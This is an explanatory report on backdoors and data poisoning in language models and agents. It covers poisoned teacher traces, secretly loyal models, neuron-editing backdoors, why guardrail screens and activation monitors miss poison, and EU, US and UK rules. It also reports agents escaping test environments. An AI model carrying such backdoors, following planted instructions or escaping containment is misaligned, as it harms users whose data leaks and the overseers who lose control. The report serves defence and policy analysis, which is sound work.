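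This can happen without a dishonest contractor. Developers often train a small agent on records of a larger "teacher" agent at work, and *Malice in Agentland* tested what happens when an attacker controls something the teacher reads. The researchers hid instructions in web pages and in a tool's output. The teacher sometimes followed them, and records of it doing so ended up in the training data. When the trained agents met the same text, they leaked user data in 91.65% of web-browsing tasks and 100% of customer-service tasks, compared with 41% and 17% before training. A developer in this position would have collected all the data itself and could honestly vouch for how it was collected.

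Banerjee, who works on AI policy at the think tank IAPS, describes a possible case in a released model. xAI's Grok 4 had trained on X posts full of jailbreaks by Pliny the Liberator, and a short prompt containing Pliny's name was reportedly enough to remove its safety restrictions. Banerjee knows of no evidence that Pliny intended this and gives no attack success rate. If the account is right, a signature from xAI on that model would still have been valid.

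Publishing accounts are another weak point. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that two malicious versions of an official Microsoft toolkit for building agents appeared on 17 November 2026. The toolkit, which has 192,534 monthly downloads, worked as usual while hidden code stole passwords and access tokens. The attacker was able to publish under the official name and uploaded the second version after the package index had quarantined the first. A user who checked only that the package came from the official source would have accepted both versions.

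An attestation would probably have exposed the malicious versions if the attacker had only upload access, because no genuine build would have matched them, but it wouldn't have helped if the attacker controlled the build system. This attack was on software, but the stolen files included Hugging Face login details, which a thief could use to upload an altered model under a trusted name.

### Controls on training data

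An early problem with inspecting training data was that the data could change between inspection and use. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues studied image datasets that were lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloaded the images. Anyone who bought an expired address could choose what later downloaders received. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images.

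A dataset that lists images by web address can include a hash of each image, so that a downloader can discard any image that has changed. This also discards images that a website has only resized. A developer can instead save a fixed snapshot of the data, record its hash and train only on the snapshot. The developer can then use the hash to check that nobody has altered the data since, but this doesn't remove poison that was already in the snapshot.

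Developers can also limit how much data they take from any one source. If the limit is 100 documents per website, an attacker who needs 250 documents has to control only three websites. The strongest attack by Hu and colleagues used roughly half a million documents, which would require about 5,000 websites. A limit is therefore much more useful against demanding payloads than against simple ones. But developers will want to exempt large, valuable sites such as Wikipedia, and some of those sites let anyone edit a page.

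Deduplication removes repeated or nearly repeated documents, which stops an attacker from filling the training data with hundreds of copies of the same page. It is much weaker against pages that share only a short trigger, and a language model can easily write such pages.

### Screening data with a language model

Nearly all of Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits failed to detect their secretly loyal models, but checking the training data worked better. The researchers mixed poisoned conversations with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, so that the poison made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data. Models trained on these three mixes still showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of the test conversations meant to bring it out.

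They drew 100 random conversations from each mix and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, to rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. They measured precision, the share of conversations with the top rating that were poisoned.

| Poisoned share of the mix | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned among them | Precision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% | 29% to 96% |
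| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 1% to 91% |

The counts are too small to show how quickly precision falls, but they suggest a reason for the fall. In each sample, two harmless conversations got the top rating. The samples should have contained about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so the monitor caught roughly a third to a half of them. A monitor that always flagged about 40% of poisoned conversations and 2% of clean ones would lose precision as the share of poisoned conversations fell.

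Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation. This is reasonable when someone has only three conversations to read. But in a pretraining corpus of 100 million documents with 250 poisoned ones, the same monitor would flag about 100 of the poisoned documents and 2 million clean ones. Checking a random sample of 100 documents instead would almost certainly find no poisoned ones.

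*Malice in Agentland* reports much worse results. The researchers screened their poisoned training data with four guardrail models, language models specialised in flagging harmful content. In one set of tests they had planted the poison directly in the data, and in the other it came from a teacher model that had obeyed hidden instructions. Each cell gives the share of poisoned examples the guardrail caught, then the share of clean examples it wrongly flagged.

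| Guardrail model | Direct, web browsing | Direct, customer service | Through the teacher, web browsing | Through the teacher, customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.11% / 0.06% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% / 0.62% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.99% / 0.80% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 7.46% / 9.32% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

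GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged about half of the clean customer-service records because they contained addresses and card numbers, as such records normally do. AprielGuard's 69.3% detection rate is the one good result, but it would have left more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned web examples in place. In the direct attack on a web agent, 225 poisoned examples were enough for the backdoor to work at least occasionally.

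The attack on the customer-service agent had a sharp threshold. Its success rate was zero with 40 poisoned examples, 1.02% with 80, and 97.13% with 100. If the same threshold applies to poisoned examples that come through the teacher, a screen would have to remove at least 120 of the 200 in that test to cut the success rate to about 1%. The best guardrail would have removed 42. A better screen could defeat an attack without catching every poisoned example, though the attacker could respond by planting more.

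The two studies probably disagree mainly because their poisoned examples looked different. Lamerton and Roger's examples showed an assistant encouraging political violence, which would alarm almost any reader. The examples in the study of agents showed a program sending information to a server, which legitimate agents do all the time and which is harmful only given what the user had asked for. The screening tools also differed. Haiku rated how concerning a whole conversation was, while the guardrails checked for known kinds of harm. When the poison came through the teacher, the data also contained the hostile instructions. This may explain why AprielGuard found so much more of the poison in the web data, but the researchers think the same instructions acted as a jailbreak on two of the other guardrails.

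The two studies also used different measures. AprielGuard found only 3.19% of the directly planted web examples, but 42% of its alarms would have been correct if 12.5% of the data had been poisoned. A reader who saw only the second figure, its precision, might think the screen worked fairly well. Lamerton and Roger's precision figures could mislead in the same way.

General-purpose models can sometimes judge the context better. *Malice in Agentland* also tested versions of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, as monitors of the agents' actions during use. GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action on the web tasks with no false alarms. On the customer-service tasks, it caught no malicious actions and wrongly flagged 89.19% of the harmless ones. Newer models may do better, but developers would have to test the screen on their own kind of data before relying on it.

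Screening can't detect some poisoned data because the data contains no visible sign of the poison. Banerjee describes an experiment on "subliminal learning" in which a model instructed to like owls wrote sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on these numbers also came to prefer owls, but only if both models had the same base. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to behave like the good Terminator of the second film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the year in which the first film takes place, the model adopted the goals of that film's evil Terminator. The training data contained neither this trigger nor this payload.

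Banerjee suggests another use for a trustworthy copy of the data. A developer could run the whole dataset through the finished model and watch for bad behaviour. If the poisoned examples contain the trigger, the model should produce the payload when it reaches them, so the developer would discover both. This would take a lot of computation for pretraining data, since computing the model's predictions alone takes about a third as much as training on the same text. It is much more practical for fine-tuning data. The method works only if the developer has some idea which payloads to look for and no insider has removed the poisoned examples after training.

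### Insiders and the limits of guarding against theft

An insider can change data after screening or weights after training. Banerjee adds that insiders may be able to read the developer's filtering code and write poisoned data that gets through the filter.

A common safeguard is two-person approval, in which the system blocks any change to the training data, code or weights until a colleague of the person proposing it approves. SLSA's highest level for source code has a similar rule. Two-person approval stops a lone insider, and also an outsider who has stolen one employee's account. It works best for changes that a person can read in full. If 100 of 100,000 new training examples are poisoned and the reviewer reads 200 at random, she has an 18% chance of seeing at least one, and she might not recognise it.

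Access limits reduce the number of people who can change a model. A developer might let researchers read the weights but allow only an automated training job to write to them, and have a different team release the model. Logs record who changed each file and its hash before and after the change. They rarely prevent an attack, but they can show which checkpoints date from before a suspicious change. The people whose actions are logged must not be able to edit the logs.

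Banerjee argues that guarding weights against theft, as many developers already do, doesn't also protect them from alteration. In his view, the research organisation RAND made a strong case for keeping weights confidential, but no equivalent framework exists for protecting their integrity. The two problems call for different controls. Stealing an 8-billion-parameter model means moving about 16 gigabytes off the developer's network, which the developer can catch by limiting outgoing traffic. Altering a model can involve much less data. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single neuron (one of the small units that make up a layer) has about 12,000 weights, so rewriting ten neurons would change about a quarter of a megabyte and send nothing out.

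An attacker with access to the servers that run a model could also replace its weights after training. Banerjee recommends signed records of how the developer trained the model, with hashes at each stage, and regular checks of the running model against a reference hash. He offers no measurements of how well such controls work and calls the defences underdeveloped.

### Microsoft's advice on altered checkpoints

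In November 2026, Microsoft published two warnings about backdoored agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) discusses Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor in a finished model by editing fewer than ten neurons.

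An attacker can add a backdoor to a model without retraining it by editing neurons the model hardly ever uses, so the model still behaves normally in standard tests. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the attacker must be able to change the stored weights, which a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could allow. This exposes models a company built itself as well as downloaded ones. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

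Direct changes to a model's weights can be harder to detect than Banerjee suggests. He gives them a lower priority because he considers them fairly easy to detect. His examples are setting weights to zero and adding random noise, and noise makes a model's errors rise sharply compared with its saved checkpoints. A Lazarus edit barely affects ordinary performance, so a developer who looked only at error rates would miss it. Comparing the weights themselves with the saved checkpoint would still reveal the change.

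Microsoft's main recommendation is to compare every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to a great many weights, whereas implanted neurons tend to appear as large changes in a few places. The comparison requires the original weights, and signatures and hashes are used to verify that they are unmodified.

Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot the edits when asked to look. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software firm Exabeam, objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs, and that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the agents would catch edits designed to evade them. This objection is fair, and Petrowitsch and colleagues' method of reordering and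 rescaling a model's internal units shows how an attacker might begin. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

Microsoft therefore also recommends limiting what a backdoored agent could do. An organisation can give the agent only the permissions it needs, run its code in an isolated environment, restrict its outgoing network traffic and require a person to approve risky commands. *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that the company is working on provenance checks, restrictions to trusted publishers and cryptographic signatures for Foundry, its platform for AI models.

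### Whether clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor

An organisation that can't verify where a model came from may not be able to remove a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on trusted data. *Malice in Agentland* tested this on agents that already had a backdoor. The customer-service agents trained on up to 5,000 clean examples, and their attack success rate stayed above 90%. The web agents trained on the originally poisoned dataset with every poisoned example removed, and their rate stayed at 100%. Both kinds of agent at first got better at their normal tasks, so the fine-tuning would have seemed to a developer to be working.

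These backdoors were unusually strong because poisoned examples had made up half of the earlier training data for the customer-service agents and a quarter for the web agents. But backdoors planted with a much smaller share of poisoned data, such as the 0.1% Hu and colleagues used, can also survive clean post-training. Others fade, including some in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* and the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted. The evidence therefore suggests that clean fine-tuning is not a reliable way to remove a backdoor.

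The researchers also tried to detect the surviving backdoors with *Watch the Weights*, which monitors prompts for unusual activations. It flagged every task that contained the trigger, but also 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks and all of the harmless web tasks. Its perfect detection rate on the web tasks is therefore meaningless. Petrowitsch and colleagues had cited a false-positive rate below 1% for the same method. The difference seems to come from calibration, in which the method learns from sample data what normal activity looks like. The customer-service samples were mostly general examples of tool use, so ordinary questions about flights looked abnormal by comparison.

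A developer who discovers a backdoor can return to a checkpoint from before the poisoned data entered and train again from there, which is a better option than fine-tuning. This is possible only if the developer kept its old checkpoints and a reliable record of the data that went into each one.

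## What laws and standards require

Some developers keep old checkpoints and training records by choice, and others because a law or a customer requires it. The rules relevant to backdoors differ in how binding they are. A law applies to everyone within its scope, and an authority can penalise those who break it. Official guidance comes from a public body but carries no penalty. A company can pay an outside auditor to confirm that it meets a certifiable standard, then show customers the certificate. A voluntary list, such as a catalogue of common security flaws, is only advice. A buyer and a supplier can write any of these texts into a contract.

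### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, a binding regulation from 2024, has a rule that explicitly mentions poisoning, but the rule doesn't apply yet. The rule covers "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, education, law enforcement and creditworthiness assessment among these uses, along with safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts. An assistant that only helps programmers write code would not normally be high-risk.

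The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs or performance. Providers, the companies that develop these systems and put them on the market, must take technical measures against attacks specific to AI. Where appropriate, these must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning (manipulation of the training data) and model poisoning (manipulation of pretrained components used in training). The article doesn't use the word "backdoor", but data poisoning covers poisoned web text and fine-tuning data, and model poisoning covers a tampered checkpoint that a provider builds on.

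The rule is less suited to cases where the attacker is the provider or works for it. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, a dishonest firm trains a bank's loan-approval model. Assessing creditworthiness is a high-risk use, so the system's provider has to guard against poisoning. If the firm sells the bank a finished system, the firm is the provider and is responsible for guarding against its own poisoning. The bank then has to rely on its contract and its own tests. If the firm supplies only a model and the bank builds its own system around it, the bank is more likely to be the provider, which has to guard against a poisoned component.

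Article 15 does not specify how thoroughly providers must check for poisoning. It requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" but sets no minimum detection rate. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not how well they can detect poisoning. The accuracy figure is little help to a buyer worried about backdoors, as the benchmark scores of Hu and colleagues' models showed. The article also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness, but sets no deadline. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in this article and the corresponding rules for general-purpose models.

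The rule was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed it. The rule will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices. The Legal 500 attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The new dates won't move automatically if the standards are still missing.

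If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. A loan-approval system launched in November 2027 could therefore run for years without having to meet Article 15. During that time it might keep learning from new and possibly poisoned data, and retraining might not count as a significant change if the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

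The Omnibus also strengthened the rules on suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system must have written agreements with the companies that supply its AI models, tools and components, and a breach of this duty can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. A provider could use such an agreement to demand signed files, build records and the origin of the training data. The duty is in the same part of the Act as the other high-risk requirements, so it has been postponed with them.

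### The most advanced general-purpose models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since 2 August 2025, all providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. The summary can help a buyer who later hears that a particular source was poisoned, but nobody could find 250 poisoned documents by reading it.

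Article 55 adds duties for the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning serious harm on a large scale. According to the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, or red-teaming. The article doesn't mention poisoning or backdoors.

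The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but create no duties of their own, give more detail. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page describes testing by the provider's own staff or by outsiders before a model first goes on the market. Its *Recital 115* page lists what the cybersecurity duty should take into account, including accidental leaks, theft, unauthorised access, cyberattacks and attempts to get round safety measures. Its suggestions include securing model weights and datasets.

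An intruder who edits the weights on a provider's server has gained unauthorised access, so this duty covers the attack. It is less clear whether the duty covers poisoned web text, because the attacker doesn't break into anything. A provider with very secure servers could still train on a poisoned page.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended Act.

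### What the EU Code of Practice adds

Article 55 leaves terms such as "adequate" undefined, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 supplies much of the detail. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a European Commission page, describes the code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared. Providers that sign the code can demonstrate compliance by following it, while others must show the Commission that they comply in another way. The page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The list doesn't include Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, whose open-weight models (Llama, R1 and Qwen) appear in much of the research on backdoors.

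That chapter, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), has one line directly about poisoned data. Under it, signatories should reduce the risk of sabotage to a model's training and use by "checking training data for indications of tampering". The line is in a section on insiders, which also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights.

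The code suggests this check, like its other measures, as a way to reach an objective, and signatories can replace it with an alternative that reaches the same objective. They must justify the choice in a Model Report that they submit to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A developer might argue that signed datasets and restricted access make sabotage unlikely enough without a separate check, even though neither would remove poison already in the data.

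The code also doesn't specify how to do the check. A developer could have a language model read every fine-tuning example, or have an employee look at a few hundred, and call either one a check for tampering. Using the guardrail models in *Malice in Agentland* would presumably qualify too, although some of them caught none of the poisoned examples in several tests.

The same chapter is precise elsewhere. It specifies encryption with at least 256-bit security, a review at least every six months of who can access the weights, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The experts who drafted the code could name a figure for encryption because engineers have agreed on what strong encryption is, but they had no comparable figure for tampered data.

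Most of the code's security measures are meant to stop people from copying or stealing weights. Signatories keep a register of every device that stores the weights, set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices and limit how fast data can leave through certain interfaces. Some measures, such as restricting who has access, also make secret changes harder. But the security appendix has no measure for hashing or signing checkpoints, or for having a second person approve changes to the weights. Banerjee criticised this gap between confidentiality and integrity. The code cites RAND's report on securing model weights as relevant guidance.

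Two limits on scope further reduce what these security measures can do about backdoors. The measures apply only until a developer publishes a model's weights, so nobody has to watch for tampered copies afterwards. They also exempt any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This exemption makes much more sense for theft than for sabotage. A thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free to download, but a bank that uses a slightly older model is just as exposed to a backdoor after someone else releases a stronger one. Since open-weight models are only months behind proprietary ones, the exemption could also cover a proprietary model soon after its release.

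### Outside evaluators under the code

The code's rules on testing may protect against backdoors more than its provision on training data does. Signatories must bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and give them adequate access, information and time. Where appropriate, evaluators get access to activations, gradients (which show how small changes would affect a model's output), a version of the model with fewer safety measures, and relevant training data. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

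Access to training data was decisive in Anthropic's auditing game, so an evaluator with the access described in the code would have a real advantage over one with only a chat window. But the words "as appropriate" let a developer argue that some evaluations, such as one for biological weapons, don't require the training data. The Model Report must describe what access evaluators had. Casper and colleagues recommended this kind of disclosure for audits, but under the code the report goes to the AI Office, and a buyer may never see it.

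The code also requires every signatory to consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A backdoor could contribute to any of them, and a secret loyalty in a widely used chatbot might well count as manipulation. But a backdoor that makes a coding assistant leave out a password check in one kind of file doesn't fit easily under any of the four, so an evaluation team could meet all the code's requirements and have no reason to test for it.

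Nor are the random samples in the Model Report likely to expose a backdoor. Suppose one evaluation prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, and the payload appears every time. The chance that five random samples include at least one such prompt is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

The AI Office can ask for more samples. Even 500 would have only a 39% chance of including one with the payload, and someone would still have to recognise it.

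One of the exceptions could let a backdoored model skip outside evaluation. Signatories don't need an outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that passed the full process. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on suitable benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and the developer must not know of any difference that could materially increase the risk. If a developer unknowingly fine-tunes the earlier model on a contractor's poisoned examples, the benchmark scores may barely change, so the new model could meet both conditions. The code does ask developers to allow a wide safety margin for missing information, but this offers little protection against a backdoor they have no reason to suspect.

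### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million.

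The power to test a model matters most for backdoors, because it lets the AI Office look for one without relying on the provider's report. But in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August 2026, when it sent requests for information to providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of the most advanced models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. On 6 November, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic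 sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that these companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. She added that formal investigations were possible.

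Those incidents did not involve backdoors, but they suggest that incident reports are an unreliable way to find them. An escaped agent leaves traces on other companies' servers, yet the Commission still learned of some escapes from journalists. A backdoor that adds a subtle flaw to a program leaves far less evidence, and the provider can't report it until someone has traced some harm back to the model.

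If that happens, the code's reporting rules could help. A report must include a root cause analysis, with the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. Suppose three companies suffer thefts after a coding assistant omits a password check. Each case alone looks like an ordinary mistake, but an investigator who compares the three reports might notice that every file mentioned the same payments library.

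### The United States

The US government has assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, to assess foreign AI systems for security weaknesses, including "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". CAISI also develops evaluation methods with the defence department and the intelligence agencies. The assignment does not require developers to search for backdoors or submit a model for assessment.

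CAISI's best-known evaluation of this kind covered DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of R1. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST announced that the DeepSeek models lagged behind in performance, cost, security and adoption. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, they were far more vulnerable to jailbreaking and to hijacking, in which an attacker gets an agent to follow malicious instructions. They also repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

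None of these findings is evidence for or against a backdoor. Jailbreaks and hijacking need no hidden rule in the weights, and a political slant in answers to ordinary questions doesn't depend on a trigger. The published summaries don't mention a search for hidden triggers, so a buyer should not treat the evaluation as a finding that DeepSeek's models have no backdoor, or as an accusation that they do. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI could in principle apply white-box methods that it could not use on a foreign model available only through a chat window.

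NIST's other contributions are non-binding guidance. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives developers and regulators common names for backdoor poisoning and related attacks. NIST's SP 800-218A, a 2024 guide to developing generative models securely, is more practical. It recommends that developers analyse data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training on it. Like the EU code's similar line on training data, it sets no standard for how much poisoned data the analysis should catch.

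California's SB 53, a binding law that took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, but the law largely lets developers decide which security measures to commit to.

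The law mentions modification as well as theft, so it covers an employee who secretly edits a few neurons. It is much less clear whether it covers poisoned data, because then the developer's own authorised training changes the weights. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but an unauthorised change to the weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a planted backdoor before anyone was hurt would not have to report it on that ground, although other developers might want to know how the attacker got in.

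### British and international standards

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and lists data poisoning among the risks that make AI different from other software. According to Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), the code has 13 principles covering five phases of a system's life, and most of them apply to developers and to the organisations that operate AI systems. The first principle covers AI security training tailored to staff roles.

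The code calls for developers to document where they got public training data and how they used it, on the grounds that they will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Like a bill of materials, this record is most useful after someone discovers the poisoned data. The government wrote the code partly as the basis for an international standard, and ETSI, a European standards body, has since turned it into one, EN 304 223.

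ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a certifiable standard for how an organisation manages AI. Its controls include a documented process for recording where data came from. Auditors check whether a company has such processes and follows them, but they don't test its models for hidden behaviour. A supplier could therefore hold a valid certificate and still sell a backdoored model.

OWASP, a non-profit group known for its rankings of common software flaws, gives the clearest description of the problem in its 2025 list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. The entry on data and model poisoning explicitly covers backdoors and triggers. OWASP warns that these are hard to find by testing, and recommends tracking the origin of data, vetting suppliers and red-teaming. The list is voluntary, but a buyer could copy its recommendations into a contract.

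### Results, processes and thresholds

| Text | Force | What it names | What it demands | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Binding on providers of high-risk systems | Data poisoning and model poisoning | Resilient systems and "appropriate" technical measures | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Binding on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Neither poisoning nor backdoors | Documented adversarial testing, adequate cybersecurity, incident reports | Applies, with enforcement since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |
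| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary, but one way to comply with Article 55 | Tampering with training data | A check or an equivalent measure, described in a report to the AI Office | Published in July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Binding on large developers of frontier models | Unauthorised modification of weights | A published framework that the developer follows | In effect since January 2026 |
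| NIST SP 800-218A | Official guidance | Poisoning of and tampering with data | Nothing; it recommends analysing data before training | Published in 2024 |
| UK code | Voluntary | Data poisoning | Records of where public training data came from, for those who adopt it | Published in January 2025; now also a standard, EN 304 223 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable | The origin of data | An audit of the organisation's processes | Published in 2023 |
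| OWASP top ten | Voluntary list | Poisoning, backdoors and triggers | Nothing; it recommends controls | 2025 edition |

The more binding texts tend to be less specific about backdoors. OWASP describes a trigger in plain terms but can't penalise anyone. Violations of Article 55 of the EU AI Act can lead to large fines, but the article doesn't mention poisoning or backdoors.

Article 15(5) comes closest to demanding a result, because it requires the system itself to be resilient. A provider whose system turned out to have a backdoor would have to argue that its measures were appropriate, not merely produce test reports, and a court or an authority would have to decide how much effort against poisoning was reasonable. The other texts in the table mainly call for a process, such as testing, documenting or following a published plan. An authority can verify a process much more easily than the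 absence of a backdoor, but a developer can complete every step and still release a backdoored model.

None of the eight texts sets a detection test or a numerical threshold for backdoors. A legislator who wanted to set one would first have to specify which backdoors it covers. Microsoft's scanner found 87.8% of the models with one fixed payload, so it would pass a requirement to detect 85% of them and fail a requirement to detect 90%, but a regulator would learn little from either result about triggers based on meaning. The legislator would also have to set a limit on false alarms.

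If EU law comes to include a test of how well a provider's methods find backdoors, the test will probably be in the harmonised standards that European standards bodies are writing for the AI Act. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. A standard could, for example, require a laboratory to plant several kinds of backdoor in copies of a model and publish how many the provider's methods found.

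## From test results to a release decision

Until such a standard exists, each organisation has to decide how much evidence it needs before using a model. It can deploy the model, deploy it with restrictions or reject it. No check can prove that a model has no backdoor, so the decision depends on how well the partial evidence from several checks agrees.

### The assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions behind that evidence. If the claim is about safety, people usually call it a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, cites earlier safety cases for cars and spacecraft.

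Even a good safety case leaves some doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls specific doubts "defeaters" and discusses which ones to resolve first. It focuses on inability arguments, which claim that a model can't cause a certain harm. Such an argument fails for a backdoor in a coding model, because any model that can write a password check can also leave one out. An inability argument can still work if it relies on limits in the model's surroundings. For example, an agent with no internet connection can't download an attacker's program, whatever its weights contain.

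The bank discussed earlier, whose supplier fine-tuned an open-weight model on a contractor's examples, might want to use the model as a coding agent for its internal software. It might then claim that version 2.1 of the agent has no backdoor that matters for this use, meaning none whose payload could put a security flaw into live software or send data out of the bank. A hidden tendency to praise one politician wouldn't matter here, but it would if the bank used the model to write to customers.

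| Part of the argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The bank runs the file that the supplier released | A valid signature | Nobody has stolen the supplier's key |
| Fine-tuning added no backdoor | The supplier's records, a clean scan, a comparison with the base model | A planted change would stand out from ordinary fine-tuning |
| The agent behaves normally when it meets likely triggers | Tests with the bank's own names, libraries and dates | The trigger is on the list, and testers recognise the payload |
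| A harmful command would do little damage | An isolated environment with no outgoing traffic | The isolation works |
| A security flaw in the agent's code would not reach live software | Review by a programmer and an automated check | Reviewers notice a flaw that was designed to look like an ordinary mistake (the weakest link) |

The last assumption is the weakest because the agent's code has to leave the isolated environment to be useful. If the trigger isn't on the testers' list, the reviewers are the only people who can stop the payload.

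### The bank's checks

The bank first asks the supplier which version of which base model it used, who wrote the fine-tuning data, who could change the data or weights, whether it keeps old checkpoints, and how soon it would report a backdoor found later. The answers can show that a supplier doesn't know where its data came from, but they won't expose a convincing liar or a problem the supplier is unaware of. They are still useful because the bank needs the name of the base model for a later comparison and can use the subjects of the training data to choose triggers to test.

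The signature check detects changes made to the file after the supplier signed it, but not problems introduced before then. The bank should also recompute the hash every time it loads the model, because an intruder could change the copy in the bank's own storage.

The next step is to run two scans. An ordinary malware scanner looks for code hidden in the files, and a backdoor scanner looks for triggers. Microsoft's backdoor scanner works best on fixed payloads, so it is better suited to finding a backdoor that always issues the same download command than the kind the bank worries about most, which adds subtle flaws to programs. Microsoft recommends using it as one part of a broader defence.

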